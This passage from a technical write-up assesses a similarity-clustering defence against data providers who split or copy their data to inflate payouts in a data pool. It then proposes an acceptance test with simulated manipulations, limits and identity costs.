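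The results are weaker evidence for the check than they appear. Burnat and Davidson developed it on the first two collections and used the film reviews to choose the 10% limit on mixed clusters. Only STL-10 was a fresh test, and the manipulator gained nothing there even without clustering, so the test couldn't show that clustering removes a real gain on data the designers hadn't already used. It did confirm that setting the threshold too low does harm, since thresholds of 0.65 and below doubled the manipulator's pay.

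The lowest acceptable threshold also depends on the 10% limit. For the news articles, it would be 0.88 if the limit were 5% and 0.76 if it were 20%.

### An acceptance test

A pool that is considering any of these rules can simulate manipulations on its own data before adopting it. The simulation should cover at least these cases:

- Pure splits into two, three, four and ten names. Some should divide the data at random, and others should separate parts that are useful only together, such as recordings and transcripts.
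- Exact copies, then copies with stronger and stronger alterations, until the altered data is no longer useful. The simulated manipulator should know the similarity threshold and try to stay just below it.
- Splitting and copying together, copying another provider's data, and withholding part of one's own.
- Several manipulators at once.
- Honest providers only, including some with similar data from a common source.

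Each provider should take a turn as the manipulator, because the one with the rarest data may gain far more than the average provider. In DataMarket-Gym, the manipulator is always the same provider.

For every run, the pool should record the manipulator's total pay minus the cost of the extra names, the change in each honest provider's pay, the share of clusters with more than one owner, and the amount left undistributed. It should also run the same manipulation without the defence. Otherwise it may credit the defence with preventing a gain that would not have occurred anyway, as could happen with STL-10.

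The pool should fix its limits in advance. It might accept a rule if no manipulation on the list gains more than 2% of honest pay after identity costs, and if no honest provider loses more than 5% compared with payments based on true ownership. The whole 95% confidence interval should meet the limit, not just the average. Under leave-one-out, for example, a three-way split gained 0.41 on average, but with a standard error of 0.36 the interval reaches about 1.12. The rule should also pass on data not used to choose its settings, where manipulation is clearly profitable without the defence.

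By this standard, clustering by similarity would pass the copying test in the main benchmark but fail the pure-split test. Making identities more expensive could offset the gains from splitting. If an honest provider earns $1,000, the measured gains from pure splits are worth $370 with one extra name, $600 with two and $780 with three. Each extra name would have to cost about $350 to keep all these gains within the 2% limit. If accounts cost less than that, the pool would need evidence of ownership or a rule that pays for each example separately.
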